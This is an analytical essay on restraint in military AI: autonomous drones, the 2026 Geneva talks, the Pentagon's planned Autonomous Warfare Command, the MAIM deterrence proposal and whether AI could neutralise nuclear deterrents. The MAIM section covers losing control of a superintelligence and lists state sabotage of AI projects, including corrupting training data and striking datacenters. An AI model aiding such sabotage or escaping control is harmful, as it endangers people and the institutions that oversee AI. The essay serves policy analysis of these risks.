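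For now, unreliability may be the strongest of these restraints. A Ukrainian drone maker told Air Force Times that automatic targeting finds less than half of the targets, because the rest are camouflaged. Ukrainian companies keep a person in charge of the final strike because they think the risk of hitting the wrong thing is too high. That restraint will weaken as the software gets better. Jamming also gives armies a reason to automate the final strike, since a drone that has lost contact with its pilot is useless unless it can finish the attack alone.

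### The Geneva decision and the Pentagon's new command

Governments have discussed rules for autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the treaty that also contains the ban on blinding lasers. At a conference in Geneva that ended on November 21, 2026, they agreed to start developing an international instrument. A group of government experts has two years to draft it and recommend whether it should be legally binding, according to *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (News, 2026).

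UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a binding treaty by the end of 2026, and seven countries, including Brazil and Austria, had proposed opening negotiations. The United States instead proposed five years of talks on optional guidelines (KPBS's *Killer robots* (2026)). Russia held up the first day by objecting to the agenda. It wanted observers to speak only at the end, but no other state supported it.

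The convention works by consensus, so either country could have stopped everything. Few countries share their opposition. *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026) reports that 163 states backed a UN resolution in October calling for negotiations, while the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counts only about a dozen opponents of a binding treaty. Supporters could leave the convention and write a treaty without the opponents, as they did with cluster munitions, but the opponents include the United States, Russia and Israel, which are among the countries whose restraint would matter most.

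The outlook for restraint on autonomous weapons is poor, judged by the criteria that favored the ban on blinding lasers. These weapons have high military value and are hard to define, and armed groups as well as states can obtain cheap ones.

The Pentagon is preparing to use more autonomous systems. On September 30, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, led by a four-star officer, to build and supply drones and other autonomous systems for all the armed services. An internal memo two months later set deadlines of early January for choosing a nominee to lead the command and October 2027 for establishing it (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

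The president can create the command himself, but the Senate has to confirm its leader, and its special budget powers may need a new law (National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*). A Senate committee has approved a similar command. The chairman of the House Armed Services Committee seems less keen, according to Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous*.

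The command would not have to use weapons that fire without human approval, since many of its drones could have remote pilots. But Legro's study of the Second World War suggests that governments are more likely to use a weapon if a powerful military service wants it. A command with its own budget and officers whose careers depend on autonomy would give autonomous weapons that kind of support, and in a war it would have plans ready for using them.

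### Why small, hidden steps are hard to forbid

A nuclear explosion is a single event that everyone can detect, and gas leaves traces in soil and in victims' bodies. An army, by contrast, can hand decisions to software gradually. Suppose its officers spend an hour checking each target the software recommends, and that time halves every year. After six years they spend less than a minute. At some point the check has become a formality, but no single year's change looks like breaking a rule, and the army can say throughout that a human makes the final decision.

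Outsiders would see the same explosions every year, however much or little humans were involved. In Minab, weapons analysts identified the missile from its fragments and could tell which country had fired it, but not how long an officer had looked at the target or whether he trusted the software too much. News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) notes that public information often does not establish how far humans were involved in an attack.

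This weakens a norm that depends on fear of blame. Suppose a government would lose 40 in reputation if others learned that it had removed human approval, but it sees only a one-in-ten chance that they will find out. Its expected loss is 4, so a military advantage worth 5 would outweigh it. Habit may even work against restraint, since each step makes the next one seem more normal.

A norm against letting machines choose whom to kill would work better if officers sincerely believed in it, because they would then follow it without outside observers. Armies could also record who approved each strike and how long that person spent reviewing it. But records that proved to a rival that people had reviewed the strikes would also reveal how the army finds its targets, and this kind of exposure is the usual obstacle to inspections.

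The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people or behave unpredictably, and to restrict the rest. A ban on targeting people has one advantage over a general demand for human control, which is that inspectors or buyers could in principle check what a weapon is built to do before a war. But a drone built to attack tanks might need only new software to attack soldiers.

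An analyst should therefore expect armies to keep using AI to select targets, and should forecast how much control humans will have over those decisions. Useful evidence would include how many targets each officer reviews, how often officers reject the AI's recommendations, and whether weapons can still attack after losing contact with their operators.

### Threatening to sabotage a rival's AI project

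Some researchers expect *superintelligence*, AI vastly better than humans at nearly all mental tasks. The first country to have it might invent weapons faster than others could respond. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of advantage. A state with the lesser kind could overpower others with cyberweapons or drones, but their nuclear forces would still deter it from threatening their survival. A state with the greater kind, which the paper calls a "strategic monopoly", could neutralize those nuclear forces too.

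Center for AI Safety head Dan Hendrycks, former Google head Eric Schmidt, and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang, who now leads AI work at Meta, argue that rivals would not wait for such a monopoly. A state that built superintelligence could use it to dominate the others, or lose control of it and endanger everyone, so other states have a reason to disable the project before it is finished. They call the resulting standoff *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction*, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age.

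They describe a series of increasingly forceful actions:

| Step | What the rival state might do |
|---|---|
| Espionage | Read the developers' messages and break into their phones to learn how far they have got |
| Covert sabotage | Use insiders or hackers to corrupt training data, damage the model or make chips fail more often |
| Overt cyberattack | Shut down a datacenter's cooling or power |
| Physical attack | Strike datacenters or the power plants that supply them |
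| Wider hostilities | Threaten things that have nothing to do with AI |

The standoff is meant to be stable because sabotage is much easier than protection. A missile can destroy a datacenter above ground. Building one underground would take three to five times as long, could raise the project's cost to several hundred billion dollars, and would still leave it open to hackers and disloyal staff. A government that expects rivals to sabotage its project has little reason to attempt a monopoly. The standoff doesn't require a treaty, although Hendrycks and colleagues recommend an understanding not to fortify datacenters, modeled on the treaty that limited missile defenses. They also recommend building large datacenters far from cities and keeping chips away from rogue actors.

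Under MAIM, a state attacks because of what its rival might soon be able to do, so it has to act on a forecast. Nuclear deterrence through mutual assured destruction doesn't require judging what the enemy is capable of, because a state retaliates after an attack.

### Four conditions for the threat to work

*Visible progress.* Satellite images can reveal a large datacenter but not the ideas that make its models better. The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold objected in 2025 that MAIM depends on rivals observing each other's progress, which is harder than the proposal suggests. A state might miss a breakthrough, or sabotage a project that was never close to one. Hendrycks and colleagues think spying is fairly easy, because a single flaw in a phone or a messaging app would expose most companies' work. They also suggest that AI inspectors could one day examine a project and report only whether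 it breaks the rules, so a state could prove its compliance without giving away secrets. That would help greatly, but both sides would have to trust the inspector.

*Clear thresholds.* The proposal treats an "intelligence recursion", in which AI research runs entirely without humans and each generation of AI designs the next, as especially dangerous. The definition is clear enough at the extreme, but a laboratory can raise AI's share of its research from 50 to 90 to 99 percent with no event to mark the change. Rivals would find it hard to tell when the threshold had been crossed, just as it is hard to tell when an officer's approval has become a formality. They could choose a simpler threshold, such as the number of chips in one project, but a company running an ordinary chatbot service might cross it too.

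*Credible threats.* The threat of sabotage deters a would-be monopolist only if the state thinks sabotage is nearly certain, because a monopoly is worth so much. Suppose a monopoly is worth 1,000, the project costs 50, and sabotage would do another 50 in damage. With a 95 percent chance of sabotage, the expected gain is 50 and the expected cost is 97.5, so the state holds back. With an 80 percent chance, the expected gain is 200 and the expected cost is 90, so it goes ahead. The threat works only if the chance of sabotage is above about 90 percent, or above 95 percent if the datacenters would earn back their cost by serving ordinary customers.

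A state considering sabotage must also weigh the risk of starting a war against the risk of a rival's monopoly. Suppose a war would be as bad for it as the monopoly, and a physical attack on datacenters has a 20 percent chance of starting one. Even if the attack is sure to work, it makes sense only when the rival has more than a 20 percent chance of getting the monopoly. A cyberattack with a 1 percent chance of starting a war makes sense whenever that chance is above 1 percent. Early in a project, when a monopoly is still unlikely, a state can believably threaten only gentler methods like cyberattacks, and such attacks may only delay the project. A threat to bomb the datacenters becomes believable late, when there may be little time left to act.

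Hendrycks and colleagues cite history to show that leaders do consider preventive attacks. In the early 1960s, for example, the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear program, but it did not attack, and China tested a bomb in 1964. Israel bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007, neither of which had nuclear weapons. This record makes threats of sabotage more credible against weaker states than between nuclear powers. But Ukraine's attack on Russian bombers shows that having nuclear weapons does not fully protect a country's bases.

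*Limited escalation.* Hendrycks and colleagues think physical attacks are probably unnecessary, because hackers can do so much. Training a large model is unpredictable, so a victim might take sabotage for an ordinary fault. Their example is Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges without starting a war. However, a victim that mistakes sabotage for a fault will repair the damage and carry on, without learning that its rival is willing to stop it. The proposal itself says that deterrence requires each side's readiness to sabotage to be common knowledge. A state could announce its readiness and hide its individual attacks, but then its rival might blame every genuine fault on sabotage and retaliate for attacks that never happened.

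Hendrycks and his colleague Adam Khoja answered the critics later in 2025, arguing that deterrence was still the best option. The original proposal presents the standoff only as a temporary way to postpone superintelligence while states work out how to check on each other. It dismisses a voluntary halt as unrealistic, because armies want the abilities that would trigger the halt and no one could verify compliance. That criticism partly applies to MAIM too, since a state that cannot tell whether a rival has halted also cannot tell when to attack it.

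MAIM seems most likely to lead to a lot of spying and hidden sabotage, which states have reason to attempt whether or not doing so deters anyone. It gives much less assurance that nobody will try for a monopoly.

### Whether AI could disarm a nuclear state

The case for attacking datacenters depends heavily on whether AI could neutralize nuclear forces. If the forces would survive, a nuclear state might lose 100 instead of 1,000 from a rival's lead. An attack with a 20 percent chance of causing a war with a loss of 1,000 would then never be worthwhile, because the expected loss from war would be 200. Goldstein and Salib (2025) accordingly argue in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* that the winner of the AI race will not "rule the world" unless AI breaks nuclear deterrence.

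Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, has claimed that superintelligent systems could locate an enemy's nuclear weapons with sensors and disable them with billions of tiny drones. Hendrycks and colleagues list similar possibilities, including that submarines could no longer hide in the ocean. Goldstein and Salib are unsure, pointing out that nuclear weapons are old, simple and spread across submarines, bombers and land-based missiles, and that hackers cannot reach a warhead with no network connection. The systems that transmit launch orders may be more vulnerable.

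Submarines are the hardest to find. Seawater absorbs light and radio waves, so searchers mostly rely on sound, and engine noise fades into the background noise of the sea. AI can pick out a faint signal, but only if it reaches a sensor. A network with many more sensors might overcome this limit.

The attacker has to find nearly all of the defender's submarines. Suppose four are at sea, and the attacker has a 90 percent chance of sinking each before it can fire. If the chances are independent, the attacker sinks all four 66 percent of the time. If retaliation would do 1,000 units of damage, the attacker's expected loss is about 340. Raising the chance to 99 percent cuts the expected loss to about 40, which an attacker with 100 to gain might accept. In practice the chances are not independent, because a flaw in the tracking method would probably affect every search. The attacker could test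 its tracking in peacetime but could never rehearse sinking all the submarines at once.

Mobile missiles are easier to see but can move after a satellite has passed. In the 1991 Gulf War, American and allied aircraft spent weeks hunting Iraq's mobile Scud launchers without one confirmed kill. Sensors are far better now, and AI can search images much faster than people. In the 2026 war, Cooper had reportedly told Washington by July that the list of targets in Iran was mostly exhausted, yet O'Connor reports that Iran was still attacking American forces in late November. This suggests a country can keep some ability to hit back after losing control of its skies to an enemy with AI targeting. It is only indirect evidence about nuclear forces, because drones are easier to hide and replace than nuclear missiles.

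Missile defense would have to stop whatever survived, and no existing system has proved able to do that. AI might help a defense tell warheads from decoys, but someone still has to build the interceptors and put them in the right place.

A breakthrough is still possible, and the three methods would reinforce each other, since a defense has fewer missiles to stop when fewer survive. In the near future, though, an attacker would be risking its cities on a system that had never worked in war.

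A false belief that AI had made a first strike safe could be nearly as dangerous as a real breakthrough. Goldstein and Salib expect a government that feared losing its deterrent to take risky precautions. It might let more officers order a launch, or build a "dead hand" that fires automatically unless someone keeps stopping it. It might also threaten to set off a hidden stockpile and ruin the global climate. Each precaution makes disarming the country harder and an accidental or unauthorized launch more likely.

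Countries without nuclear weapons or a nuclear ally would be vulnerable even if deterrence held. Goldstein and Salib think the leading AI power could win proxy wars almost at will without attacking nuclear states' own territory. That fits the history of poison gas, whose victims mostly could not retaliate with gas. This suggests that a state with a large lead in AI would use that lead first against weaker countries.

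### A promise to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons

In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither government seems to have publicly withdrawn that statement, but it is not a treaty and does not oblige Biden's successor to repeat it. It would still let a president rely on AI to warn of an attack, list the options and estimate what the enemy will do, as long as the president made the final decision.

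Both governments could easily agree to the 2024 statement because neither wanted to give up the decision. A breach would be almost impossible to detect, since outsiders cannot inspect either country's command system. When Hegseth announced the new command, The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities* reported that security experts from both countries were calling for limits on military AI, including in nuclear weapons, so they evidently did not think the statement had settled the matter.
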